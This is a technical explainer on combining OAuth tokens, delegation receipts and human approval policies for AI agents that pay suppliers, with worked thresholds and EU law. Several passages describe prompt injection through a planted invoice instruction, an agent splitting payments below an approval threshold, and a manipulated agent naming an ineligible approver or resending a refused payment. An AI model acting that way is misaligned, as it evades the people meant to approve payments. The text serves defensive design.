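# How OAuth and delegation receipts for AI agents work with human approval policies

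## What access tokens, delegation receipts and approval policies settle

OAuth is a family of standards that lets a person or an organisation give software limited access to an online service without sharing a password. Agents built on language models now use it to read mail, change records and move money. The credential they receive is called an access token. Some draft protocols add a delegation receipt, a record the user signs in advance that states which classes of action an agent may take. Companies and laws often also require approval policies, which specify which actions need a person's approval, who can give it and under what conditions. Different groups designed these layers for different purposes, so a developer who combines them has to know what each one settles.

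Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A software vendor built the agent and runs it, which makes the vendor the operator. The agent holds a valid access token for the bank's payment service. Its user, an accounts-payable clerk, has signed a delegation receipt that allows it to pay invoices from the company's listed suppliers. One of these suppliers sends an invoice for €40,000. The company requires a manager's approval for payments that large, and no manager has looked at the invoice.

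The valid token shows that this software may request payments from the bank, and the valid receipt shows that the clerk gave the agent this kind of work. The company's policy, which may have been written long before the company had an agent, determines whether this particular payment needs a manager's approval. If it does, an agent that treats its token as permission to pay will break the policy even though the token passes every check.

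### From consent to token to service call

Before OAuth, an application that wanted a user's data needed the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused. The application stored the password, typically in clear text, and gained far more access than it needed. The user could revoke one application's access only by changing the password, which also shut out all the others. With OAuth, an authorisation server instead issues the application its own credential, with limited scope and lifetime.

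OAuth defines four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access to the protected resource, here the manufacturer acting through the clerk. The client is the application that makes requests on the owner's behalf, here the agent. The authorisation server authenticates the owner, obtains authorisation and issues access tokens. The resource server holds the data or performs the action, here the bank's payment service. The bank may run both servers.

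*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as an OAuth client, so the scheme needs no new role. For access that a user delegates, it recommends the authorisation code flow. In the payment case, this flow runs as follows.

1. The agent sends the clerk's browser to the authorisation server with a request for access to payments.
2. The clerk signs in there and approves the request. The server sends the browser back to the agent with an authorisation code, a temporary credential that stands for the grant.
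3. The agent authenticates itself to the authorisation server and presents the code.
4. The server checks both and issues an access token.
5. The agent calls the payment service and presents the token.
6. The payment service validates the token and, if it is valid, serves the request.

The clerk takes part only at the start. A refresh token, which the server may issue alongside the access token, lets the agent obtain new access tokens without the clerk. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the draft successor to the 2012 standard, gives the example of a server that keeps extending a refresh token as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. With that setting, an agent that pays invoices daily could work indefinitely after a single consent. In another flow, the client credentials grant, no person takes part. The agent authenticates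 with its own credentials and uses access that somebody arranged with the authorisation server beforehand.

The token's scope limits what the agent can do with it. Scope is a list of space-separated text strings. Each authorisation server chooses its own strings, because OAuth defines none, and the resource server has to enforce them. A bank might define one string for reading statements and another for making payments. But unless the bank includes an amount in the string, "payments.create" covers a payment of €40,000 as well as one of €40. The string also doesn't record that a manager has seen an invoice.

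Hardt and colleagues present it as an advantage of OAuth that the authorisation server evaluates policy only when it creates a token, so each resource server can validate the token without evaluating the policy itself. This works for rules about kinds of access, but not for a rule about payments whose amounts nobody knew when the server issued the token. Their draft still allows for such rules, because the resource server must check that the token meets its "other policy requirements" as well as checking the token's expiry, resource and scope. A bank therefore follows OAuth when it refuses a payment that lacks a manager's approval, even if the token is otherwise valid.

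### Authentication, consent, delegation, authorisation and approval

Several things should have happened before €40,000 leaves the account, and a record of one is no proof of another.

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, separates authenticating the agent software from authenticating the human user, whose intention to delegate must also be captured. In the payment case, the authorisation server authenticates the clerk at sign-in and the agent when it redeems the code. OAuth does not define how the clerk signs in, so Hardt and colleagues class it as an authorisation protocol and leave user authentication to companion standards such as OpenID Connect. In practice, authentication is often cruder than the standards. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only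 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. A bank that sees a shared key cannot tell which agent sent a payment or on whose behalf.

Consent is the user's agreement to the access that a client requests. The clerk consented on the authorisation server's page, perhaps weeks before the invoice existed. The token alone does not prove this, because a valid token can exist without any individual having agreed to anything on a screen. Under the OAuth 2.1 draft, the authorisation server authenticates the owner and "may request" consent. South also sees merit in central company policies that spare employees a prompt for every tool.

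Delegation passes some of one party's authority to another while keeping the two distinguishable. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* contrasts it with impersonation, in which the service that receives the token sees only the person impersonated. If the clerk delegates, the bank's log can show the agent paying on the clerk's behalf, whereas under impersonation it shows the clerk paying. According to South, agents today often act indistinguishably from their users, which makes it hard to establish afterwards whether a person or a program made the payment.

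Delegation receipts cover an earlier step, the user's grant of authority to the operator. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, observes that authority passes from user to operator to agent to service, and that the user's grant is usually recorded only as a chat message, a ticked box or terms of service. If a payment goes wrong, the vendor's logs are the only record of what the clerk allowed. If the vendor later rewrites the agent's instructions, the clerk cannot detect the change. Under the protocol, the clerk signs a receipt before the agent starts work. The receipt states what the agent may do and is tied to the vendor's instructions.

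Nelson goes a little too far in saying that OAuth leaves this gap open because the operator controls the grant. In the code flow, the clerk signs in at the authorisation server, and the vendor never sees the clerk's credentials. The vendor does control which scopes the agent requests and what instructions it runs on afterwards, and OAuth keeps no record of those instructions. OAuth and delegation receipts are therefore complementary, as Nelson also says. Neither can pass on authority that the clerk lacks. If the clerk may not release €40,000 alone, the clerk's signature cannot let an agent do it.

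Authorisation is the decision that a request may go ahead under the rules in force. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, in a guide to access control for US federal agencies, describe it as checking the attributes of the subject, the object, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against policy. For the invoice, the subject is the agent acting for the clerk, the object is the company's account and the operation is a payment of €40,000. Kasselman and colleagues warn against mistaking a dialogue box for this decision. If the agent's own interface asks the clerk to confirm the payment and the clerk clicks yes, the click does not authorise the payment until the agent ties it to a grant from the authorisation server.

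Approval is a named person's agreement to one exact action before it happens. The manager reads the invoice, checks the supplier and the amount, and agrees to that payment only. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft protocol for recording such agreements, distinguishes the trust between an approver and an action from the trust between user and operator that Nelson addresses. An approval is only one input to authorisation, so even with the manager's agreement, the agent cannot pay if its token has expired.

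### Where agents strain OAuth's assumptions

According to South, OAuth 2.1 works well for agents within a single trust domain, such as one company's systems, while the user waits for the result. South adds that the framework may fall short when agents work across organisations, with high autonomy or long after the user has left.

The consent step needs a person at the screen, but an accounts-payable agent may work through the night, and a long task can outlast its access token. Refresh tokens let the agent continue under the old consent, without any new judgement about the invoice at hand. Asking the clerk every time is a poor remedy. South expects users to face thousands of requests as agents multiply, and to approve them by reflex. But granting broad permission in advance conflicts with the security principle of least privilege, under which software holds no more access than its task needs.

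OAuth also handles a single step of delegation better than a chain. Suppose the payment agent hands the transfer to a foreign-currency agent. Token Exchange, an extension to OAuth, lets a client trade one token for another, and the new token can list the parties that acted earlier. But Jones and colleagues direct the receiving service to base its decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor, and they call earlier actors "informational only". The bank can see that the invoice agent came first, but it is not supposed to refuse the payment for that reason. The exchange also doesn't tightly link the two tokens, so revoking the old one does not by itself revoke the new one.

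Otsuka and colleagues rate OAuth 2.0 as a partial solution for agents because it handles one hop of delegation but has no method for several. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. If a company's approval rule depends on which agent started a payment, the company will lose that information at the second hop, or at least will no longer be able to rely on it.

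Conventional client software takes structured input, and a click on a button leaves a fairly clear record of what the user wanted. By contrast, in South's example, which is close to the payment case, a user uploads a scanned invoice with a spoken instruction, and the agent has to infer both the task and the extent of its authority. The same model can also respond differently to the same input. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee its behaviour.

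Attackers can exploit this by planting instructions in text that the model reads, a technique called prompt injection. Partly for this reason, Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials. The ban protects the token from theft, but the agent can still use the token, validly under OAuth, to make a payment because of instructions planted in an invoice.

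*OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of September 2026 meetings where the OAuth working group examined whether long-standing assumptions still hold as agents act with less direct human involvement.

### The standing of the documents

Proposals to close these gaps differ greatly in authority. Most come through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes its finished documents as numbered RFCs. Not every RFC is a standard. OAuth 2.0 (RFC 6749) is on the standards track, and its front matter records public review, the consensus of the IETF community and approval by the IETF's steering group. The IETF published OAuth 1.0, the work of a small ad hoc community, as an informational document.

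Before publication, a text is an Internet-Draft. It lapses after six months unless its authors renew it, and people should cite it only as work in progress. Anyone may submit one, and an individual draft commits only its authors. Once a working group adopts a draft, the group takes over its development and may still change any part of it. The file names of adopted drafts begin with "draft-ietf", while those of individual drafts often begin with "draft" and an author's name. The agent draft by Kasselman and colleagues began as an individual submission. The IETF's working group on workload identity then adopted it, and draft-ietf-wimse-aims has replaced it.

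| Document | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 (Hardt) | RFC on the standards track, published October 2012 |
| Token Exchange (Jones and colleagues) | RFC on the standards track, a Proposed Standard |
| OAuth 2.1 (Hardt and colleagues) | Working-group draft of September 2026; the group's target for sending it to the steering group is December 2026 |
| Agent authentication and authorisation (Kasselman and colleagues) | Former individual draft, now a working-group draft under a new name |
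| Delegation Receipt Protocol (Nelson) | Individual draft; lapses on 15 December 2026 unless renewed |

Nelson's draft is intended to be informational, so publishing it as such would not put it on the standards track. A product that supports delegation receipts today implements one author's draft, and two such products may follow different revisions of it.

### Decision points and enforcement points

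Engineers who design access control divide the work of applying a policy between two components. The decision point determines whether an action is permitted, refused or in need of approval, and the enforcement point acts on that decision and can stop the action. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a final specification from the OpenID Foundation, defines how the two exchange requests and decisions, regardless of how each works internally. The specification doesn't prescribe a policy language, so a company still has to write its rule about managers in some other form.

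In the payment case, several components could serve as decision points or enforcement points. The authorisation server makes a decision when it issues a token, and the payment service enforces the token's scope. Nelson requires the agent to verify a receipt before it acts, and the company may run a policy engine that contains the manager rule. That rule can reliably block the €40,000 transfer only if a component that can stop the transfer checks with a decision point that holds the rule. If the company's engine returns "needs approval" to the agent, but the bank accepts any payment request with a valid token, the agent is the only enforcement point for the manager rule. A faulty or manipulated agent can then pay without approval.

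### Necessary without being sufficient

The interoperability problem can be stated exactly. For a given action, let T mean that the token is valid and its scope covers the action, R that a valid delegation receipt covers it, and A that an eligible approver agreed to that exact action. A company that requires receipts would permit a large payment only if T, R and A all hold. If T or R fails, the payment must not go ahead, but if both hold, the decision still depends on A. A company that does not use receipts can drop R, but the decision still depends on A when T holds.

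OAuth's basic error codes don't include one for a request that is still waiting for a manager's approval. Hardt and colleagues define three codes for a failed request to a resource server, which cover a malformed request, an invalid token and insufficient scope. If the bank reports an invalid token, the agent may fetch a new one and try again, with the same result. If it reports insufficient scope, the agent may ask for wider access, which the company is unlikely to want. Extensions can define more codes, but the bank and every agent that calls it then have to support the same extension.

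The layers also describe the payment at different levels of detail. A scope string names a kind of access, a receipt lists operations and resources, and an approval concerns one sum to one payee. A manager who approved €40,000 to a supplier's usual bank account has not approved the same sum to a new account, though the token and the receipt might well cover both payments. A service that collects all three must therefore check that they concern the same action before combining them.

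## Writing an approval policy that software can apply

Most approval policies start out loosely worded, such as "large payments need sign-off". An experienced accounts clerk can apply that policy because they know roughly what counts as large and whom to ask, but a decision point needs a condition that is either true or false for every payment the agent might request.

### From a goal to enforceable rules

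Researchers in computer systems management call this work policy refinement. *Policy Hierarchies for Distributed Systems Management* (Moffett and Sloman, 1993) is an early account that arranges policies in levels. A policy that one person makes as a plan for meeting an objective becomes an objective for the people it addresses, who must make their own plans to meet it. Refinement continues until the policies specify actions that a system can carry out or block. In the payment case, the levels might look like this.

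1. The board wants the company to avoid losing money to mistaken or fraudulent payments.
2. The finance director decides that someone else must check large payments before they go out.
3. The finance department sets the amounts and lists the managers who may approve.
4. The payment system holds each request until it has the approvals it needs.

Moffett and Sloman also separate authority policies, which give someone the power to act, from imperatival policies, which make someone responsible for acting. The sign-off sentence should produce both, giving managers the authority to approve a payment and giving someone the duty to look at each request in time. Policy writers can easily record only the authority, since that is the part software enforces, and then requests pile up that nobody is obliged to answer.

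People have done most of this work by hand. In *Decomposition techniques for policy refinement* (2010), Craven, Lobo, Sloman and colleagues noted that few concrete approaches to automating it had emerged. Their first steps covered both obligations and authorisations, and included methods for breaking actions into smaller ones. But no method can derive a threshold of €10,000 from the board's goal alone, because the figure also depends on how much checking the company is willing to pay for. A lower threshold means more requests and more of the reflexive approvals that South expects.

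### The elements of the rule

Eight questions turn the sentence into conditions. The manufacturer answers them as follows.

| Element | The manufacturer's answer |
|---|---|
| Action class | Any transfer of money from a company account to a supplier at an agent's request |
| Threshold | Up to €10,000 to a known supplier: no approver. Above €10,000: one. Above €100,000: two. A new supplier: at least one, whatever the amount |
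| Who may approve | Finance managers on the company's list of approvers |
| Who may not | The clerk for whom the agent acts, anyone who entered or changed the supplier's details, and any software |
| What the approver must see | The amount, payee, bank account and invoice, whether the supplier is new, and recent payments to the same supplier |
| How long an approval lasts | 24 hours |
| One action or many | One payment, or one batch with a fixed total and a fixed list of payees |
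| If nobody answers | After four hours the request goes to another manager on the list. After 24 hours it lapses and the company does not pay |

The action class should describe an effect, in this case money leaving an account. If the rule covered only calls to one payment function, an agent could avoid it by setting up a standing order. Changing a supplier's bank details doesn't move money, but it determines where the next payment goes, so it needs its own rule.

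"Up to €10,000" includes €10,000, so the code must treat a payment of exactly that amount as within the limit. For payments in dollars, the company must specify which exchange rate to use and from which day. The manufacturer treats a supplier as "known" only if a finance manager has already confirmed both the firm and the bank account that will receive the money. A familiar supplier with a new account number therefore counts as new, which blocks a common method of invoice fraud.

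Exclusions take priority over the list of approvers. A finance manager who entered a supplier's details can approve other payments but not payments to that supplier. If a payment needs two approvers, they must be different people, so a manager with two user accounts counts once. In a small firm the exclusions may leave nobody eligible, so the policy should name a fallback, such as a director.

A longer approval lifetime gives people more time to act but makes it more likely that the facts they saw have changed. When a payment needs two approvers, both approvals must still be valid when the money is sent. A change to the amount or the account ends an approval immediately, however recent it is.

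An approval policy must define what happens when no one responds, because otherwise the software will wait indefinitely or do whatever the programmer chose. If a payment went ahead unless someone objected, the managers could only veto it, and one requested on a Friday night might go through before anyone saw the request. Refusing by default suits payments, since paying a supplier late usually costs less than paying a fraudster, but it is much less suitable for a request to shut a leaking valve.

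### Three test payments

Let *a* be the amount in euros and *t(a)* the number of approvers that the amount alone requires:

- *t(a)* = 0 if *a* ≤ 10,000
- *t(a)* = 1 if 10,000 < *a* ≤ 100,000
- *t(a)* = 2 if *a* > 100,000

Let *s* be 1 for a new supplier and 0 for a known one. The payment then needs *n* = max(*t(a)*, *s*) approvers.

| Payment | Known supplier | New supplier |
|---|---|---|
| €4,000 | 0 | 1 |
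| €40,000 | 1 | 1 |
| €250,000 | 2 | 2 |

The formula takes the larger of the two numbers because a new supplier needs "at least one" approver. Adding them instead would require two managers for a €40,000 payment to a new supplier and three for €250,000. The approval condition A holds once *n* different eligible people have agreed to the exact payment. For a €4,000 payment to a known supplier, *n* is zero, so the condition holds without anyone's agreement, but the token and the receipt must still be valid.

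### Four payments of €9,500

Now suppose the agent pays one known supplier €9,500 four times within an hour. Each payment is below the threshold, so €38,000 leaves the company without a manager seeing it, even though a single payment of that amount would have needed approval. This can happen without anyone planning it, if the supplier sends four invoices or if an agent whose larger request stalled finds that smaller ones go through.

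The remedy is to apply the thresholds to a running total. Let *S* be the sum of all other payments to the same supplier that the company has made in the past 24 hours or that are still pending. The rule becomes *n* = max(*t(a + S)*, *s*). Comparing the approvers needed under three designs shows why the total should include the payment under consideration.

| Payment | Limit per payment | Total of earlier payments only | Total including this payment |
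|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 (€9,500) |
| Second | 0 | 0 (€9,500) | 1 (€19,000) |
| Third | 0 | 1 (€19,000) | 1 (€28,500) |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 (€28,500) | 1 (€38,000) |

With the last design, the first payment goes out and the second waits for a manager's approval. The agent can then request approval for the remaining three as one batch of €28,500. The manager has to see the earlier payment too, because each invoice on its own looks like a routine €9,500 payment.

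EU payment law has a cumulative limit of this sort. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets banks skip their usual authentication of the payer for a remote payment of up to €30 if the payer's earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Because only earlier payments count, a payer can make four payments of €30, totaling €120, before the fifth triggers a check. A bank that uses the count instead can let through six, totaling €180. The extra payment hardly matters at these amounts, but at the manufacturer the same wording would allow €19,000 to be paid out without approval.

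The regulation's counter also restarts after each authentication, and the manufacturer should not copy this because it has a second threshold to enforce. Suppose the agent makes three payments of €80,000 to one supplier in a day. If the total went back to zero after each approval, the agent could pay out €240,000 with only one manager approving each payment. If approved payments stay in the total, the second payment brings it to €160,000 and needs two managers. This does create some unnecessary work, because after a properly approved payment of €95,000, a further €6,000 on the same day also needs two managers.

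A 24-hour window still allows one payment of €9,500 a day, or €285,000 over 30 days. A second limit over a month would catch that, but the company would have to set it separately for each supplier to avoid blocking ordinary trade with the largest ones.

The total must also stay correct when requests arrive simultaneously. If four requests arrive in the same second and the decision point checks each against a total of zero, all four pass. The decision point should therefore add each payment to the total before it answers the next request, and subtract it if the payment fails. It should keep one total per supplier across all agents and tokens, since two agents with separate totals could each pay €9,500.

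Each per-payment threshold was a reasonable translation of the finance director's policy, but together the thresholds did not achieve the board's goal. Refinement can also remove human judgment. A clerk who applied the original sentence might have queried an odd invoice for €3,000, but software that only compares the amount with a threshold won't. The reason for a number also tends to get lost once the number is in code, and then nobody knows whether to change it when prices rise or the business grows. Recording the goal beside each rule helps. Before the rule goes live, someone should also look for sequences of actions that satisfy every condition and still defeat the goal.

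### Payment authentication tied to amount and payee

The bank has its own legal duty to check a payment with the payer. The European Banking Authority explains that the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication when a payer initiates an electronic payment. For remote payments, the authentication must link the transaction to a specific amount and payee. The European Commission's regulation, which has applied since 14 September 2019, defines how this link works.

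1. The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The payer authenticates with at least two elements from the categories of knowledge, such as a password, possession, such as a phone, and inherence, such as a fingerprint.
3. The authentication produces a code specific to that amount and that payee.
4. The bank accepts the code only once, and any change to the amount or the payee makes it invalid.

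For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and to the payees. According to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority, a batch may contain too many payments for the payer to be made aware of every payee. The manufacturer's managers would have the same difficulty with a batch of 300 invoices, which is a good reason to cap batch size.

A company can use this link as a model for its own approvals, but the bank's check does not replace them. Strong customer authentication identifies the payer. If a clerk holds the company's banking credentials, the clerk can authenticate a €250,000 payment that no manager has approved, and the bank will still have met its duty. The code also isn't tied to an invoice, so the clerk could authenticate two payments for the same invoice.

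The regulation also exempts several types of payment. Banks may use these exemptions but do not have to.

| Exemption | Main condition | Could it cover €40,000 to a supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted payee | The payer has put the payee on a list, and strong authentication protected the creation of the list and every change to it | Yes, as it has no limit on the amount |
| Recurring payment | The same amount goes to the same payee, after strong authentication of the series | Only within such a series |
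| Own accounts | Payer and payee are the same person or company, with both accounts at one provider | No |
| Low value | Up to €30, with the cumulative limit described above | No |
| Corporate process | Only non-consumers can use the process, and the authorities are satisfied that it is at least as secure | Yes, if the bank's process qualifies |
| Low risk | Up to €500 at most, with low measured fraud and no warning signs | No |

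Other exemptions cover limited access to account information, contactless payments of up to €50 and unattended terminals for transport fares and parking.

The trusted-payee exemption matters most for the manufacturer. If the supplier is on the company's list of trusted payees at the bank, the bank may lawfully execute the €40,000 payment without asking anyone to authenticate it. The company's own requirement for a manager's approval still applies, and may be the only step that involves a person.

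Agents also make the bank's job harder. The law firm Freshfields (2026) lists strong customer authentication among the regulatory concerns with agent-initiated payments, and says payment providers must work out how to verify an agent's legitimacy and whether they can ensure that a payment matches the payer's instructions. The agent cannot work alone at night if the clerk has to authenticate every payment. It can if the bank relies on an exemption, but then the bank gets no new evidence of what the clerk wanted.

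A Payment Services Regulation and a third directive are due to replace these rules, but neither is law yet. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its positions on both on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, and that the European Parliament's second reading, signature and publication were still to come. PwC Legal says the new rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, so the current rules should govern payments until at least autumn 2028.

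The compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2026) keeps the link to a specific amount and payee. It leaves the European Banking Authority to draft new exemptions based on fraud risk, the amount or recurrence of the payment, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. The limits of €30 and €500 may therefore change. A bank that uses an exemption could still demand authentication when it judges the risk too high.

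### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Companies sometimes assume that the EU's AI Act obliges them to have a person approve what an AI system does. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026, and for most systems the duty is broader and looser than that. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

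- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure

None of these abilities implies a duty to approve each action in advance, so monitoring and a stop button may be enough for some systems.

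Paragraph 5 requires a check before action, but only for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a database. The organisation using the system may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. These people must have "the necessary competence, training and authority". The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

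The Act's explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the two people may come from one or more entities and may include the person operating the system. The manufacturer's rule is stricter on this point, because it excludes the clerk for whom the agent acts. A policy that requires two people therefore has to specify whether the person using the agent can be one of them.

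Article 14 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed it along with the other requirements for high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, as 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems under Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products such as machinery, the date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Annex III does not list paying a company's suppliers, so the manufacturer should present its approval rule as its own policy and not as a requirement of the Act.

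### Words a machine can test and words that need judgement

Both laws, like company policies, mix conditions that software can evaluate with conditions it cannot, often in a single phrase.

| Wording | What software can test | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Above €10,000" | The amount, at a fixed exchange rate | Nothing |
| "Known supplier" | Whether the firm and the account are on the list | Whether the firm is genuine, when someone adds it |
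| "Two people separately" | Whether two different people each gave an approval | Whether each of them examined the case |
| "Competence, training and authority" | Training records and current role | Whether the person is competent |
| "Aware of the amount and payee" | Whether the screen displayed them | Whether the payer took them in |
| "Unusual payment" | How far it departs from past payments | Whether there is a good explanation |

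Policy writers often replace a word that needs judgement with a fact on record. For example, "competent" becomes "completed the fraud course within the past year". Software can test the new condition, but it is weaker because someone can complete the course and still be a careless approver. The written policy should also keep the original word, so that reviewers can check whether the substitute still works.

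"Unusual" is harder because software can only estimate it. The low-risk exemption in the European Commission's payment regulation relies on such an estimate. Banks score each transaction for signs such as abnormal spending or an unexpected location, but they must also keep their measured fraud rate low. For credit transfers of up to €500, the rate can be no higher than 0.005%. If it stays above that level for two consecutive quarters, the bank has to stop using the exemption for payments in that range. The manufacturer could limit its own scoring more simply by letting a high risk score add an approver but never letting a low one remove an approver. A score that was too high would then take a few minutes of a manager's time, and the fixed thresholds would still apply whatever the score.

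A testable condition is reliable only if the data it uses is accurate. If the agent reports that a supplier is known or that a payment is the first of the day, an instruction planted in an invoice can change what it reports. The decision point should take those facts from the supplier list and the payment ledger, and the agent should not be able to edit either.

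## Expressing approval requirements with existing OAuth standards

The manufacturer's rule requires one manager to approve a €40,000 payment to a known supplier, but a token with the scope "payments.create" does not give the bank's servers this information. Several OAuth extensions can express parts of the rule, and the company can combine them if its bank supports them. These extensions are mostly designed for a single user who authorises their own transaction. At the manufacturer, a clerk delegates and a manager approves, and much of the extra work comes from this difference.

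### Describing the payment in structured fields

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), published as RFC 9396, a Proposed Standard, defines a request parameter called "authorization_details". The parameter holds a list of objects in JSON, a common text format for data. Each object has a type, which determines the other fields it may contain. For the supplier payment, the object might look like this.

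```json
{
  "type": "https://bank.example/supplier-payment",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "40000.00"},
  "creditorName": "Example Supplier",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE02100100109307118603"},
  "debtorAccount": {"iban": "DE40100100103307118608"},
  "invoice": "2026-1187"
}
```

The agent uses the object in an ordinary OAuth flow.

1. The agent includes the object in its request to the authorisation server.
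2. The server checks the object against the definition of its type. It must refuse an unknown type, an unknown field or an object that lacks a required field.
3. The server shows the details to the user and asks for consent.
4. The server issues a token tied to those details and returns the granted details to the agent.
5. The payment service reads the details in the token, or asks the authorisation server for them (a query called introspection), and compares them with the payment order.

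The object can carry the action class, the amount, the payee, both accounts and the invoice number. For a batch, the agent should send one object per payment. Under the RFC, an object covers every combination of the values in its common fields, so listing two actions and two locations covers all four pairings. A badly designed batch type that listed amounts and payees separately might likewise permit pairings that the manager never saw.

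RFC 9396 has no field for who must approve, who may not approve, or how long an approval lasts. The bank could add such a field to its own authorization details type, and because servers must refuse unknown fields, no server could silently ignore the new condition. But the agent fills in the authorization details object, so the number of approvers required has to come from the decision point.

Lodderstedt and colleagues define no standard way to tell whether a changed request would grant more than the original, because the meaning of the fields depends on the API. They also require servers to compare strings without normalising them, so "40000.00" does not match "40000", and an account number with spaces does not match the same number without them. The company can use this strictness for approvals by fixing one format and treating any difference as a new payment. It should also set the paying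 account before the manager sees the request, because the RFC lets the authorisation server add such details during consent, and a manager who approved the earlier version would not have seen them.

Each bank can define its own payment type, so an agent that works with two banks may need two integrations. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard error for requests with too little detail and a way for agents to look up what a type requires. The proposal is still an Internet-Draft.

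Structured fields describe what the agent asks for, which may differ from what it gets. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The price, order and delivery receipt are all correct, yet the provider delivers an administrator's credential. Such a mismatch is less likely with a supplier payment. If the manufacturer extends its approval rule to cloud services, it should check what arrives as well as what the agent ordered.

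### Why a fresh login does not prove approval

A bank may want better evidence that the right person is present before it releases €40,000. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) lets a resource server request that evidence. The protocol is RFC 9470, also a Proposed Standard.

1. The agent requests the payment with its existing token.
2. The payment service refuses with the error "insufficient_user_authentication". It can list acceptable kinds of login in a field called "acr_values" and set the maximum time since the last active login, in seconds, in "max_age".
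3. The agent sends the clerk's browser to the authorisation server with the same values.
4. The clerk logs in again, and the server issues a new token that records the time and kind of login.
5. The agent repeats the request with the new token.

This mechanism can support a threshold. Bertocci and Campbell describe a shopping service that demands stronger authentication for purchases above an amount it calculates itself, using logic hidden from the authorisation server. The bank could do the same with a €10,000 threshold, even though nobody knew the transaction amount when the authorisation server issued the first token.

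The protocol doesn't carry the manager's approval. The challenge has no field for naming a second person, so the clerk logs in again. If the manager logged in instead, the token would show when and how they logged in, but not whether they had seen an invoice. People log in for many reasons, and an agent can open a login page at any time.

The new token may also cover more than one payment. With a "max_age" of 300 seconds and a scope of "payments.create", the agent could send ten payments within five minutes of one login, and all would pass the check. In Bertocci and Campbell's sample, the server issued the token two seconds after the user logged in, and the token lasts nearly 47 minutes. Renewing a token does not reset the recorded login time, so the agent cannot make an old login look recent.

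Step-up authentication is still useful in an approval process because an approval from a stolen session doesn't show that the real user agreed. The authorisation server can require a strong login and, during the same visit, show the structured payment details and ask for consent. The consent to those details is the evidence of approval, and the login helps show who gave it.

Bertocci and Campbell also say that if the server cannot perform the login that the bank requires, it should return an error instead of an inadequate token. Otherwise, the agent would keep presenting tokens that the bank had already rejected. The flow still needs somebody at a browser, so the agent needs another way to reach the manager if the invoice arrives at night or the manager has never used the agent.

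### Reaching the manager on another device

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA; Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), a final specification of the OpenID Foundation, provides a way for an agent to request a person's approval. The agent contacts the authorisation server directly, and the server contacts the person, usually on a smartphone.

1. The agent sends a request with exactly one hint that identifies the user, such as an email address or user name.
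2. The server replies at once with a request identifier, "auth_req_id", and the time at which it expires.
3. The server authenticates the user on their own device and asks for a decision.
4. The agent collects the result. In poll mode it asks repeatedly, in ping mode the server tells it when to ask, and in push mode the server sends the tokens to an address that the agent's developer registered.

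Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* recommends this flow for actions such as stock purchases. Auth0 sells a product that implements the flow. The agent can continue with other work while it waits for approval, which suits an accounts department whose managers may take hours to answer.

CIBA lets the agent ask a particular manager for approval and suggest a time limit, which the server doesn't have to use. It can also report that a request is still waiting for an answer, which OAuth's basic error codes can't do. The manufacturer can match the possible results to its policy.

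| Result | Meaning | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| "authorization_pending" | The manager has not answered | Wait |
| "slow_down" | No answer yet, and the agent is asking too often | Wait at least five seconds longer between requests |
| "expired_token" | The request ran out of time | Ask another manager, or stop if 24 hours have passed |
| "access_denied" | The manager refused | Do not pay |
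| Access token | The manager agreed | Pay, if all other conditions hold |

CIBA does not prevent the agent from sending the same payment to a second manager after the first has refused. The manufacturer therefore has to record each refusal against the payment, for example under an action digest, which is a hash of a standardised description of the payment. It also has to control who receives the request. The agent supplies the hint, so a manipulated agent could name the clerk, or a manager who entered the supplier's details, and CIBA does not check whether the person named is eligible to approve. Each request can identify only one person, so a payment above €100,000 needs two requests, followed by a check that two different people answered.

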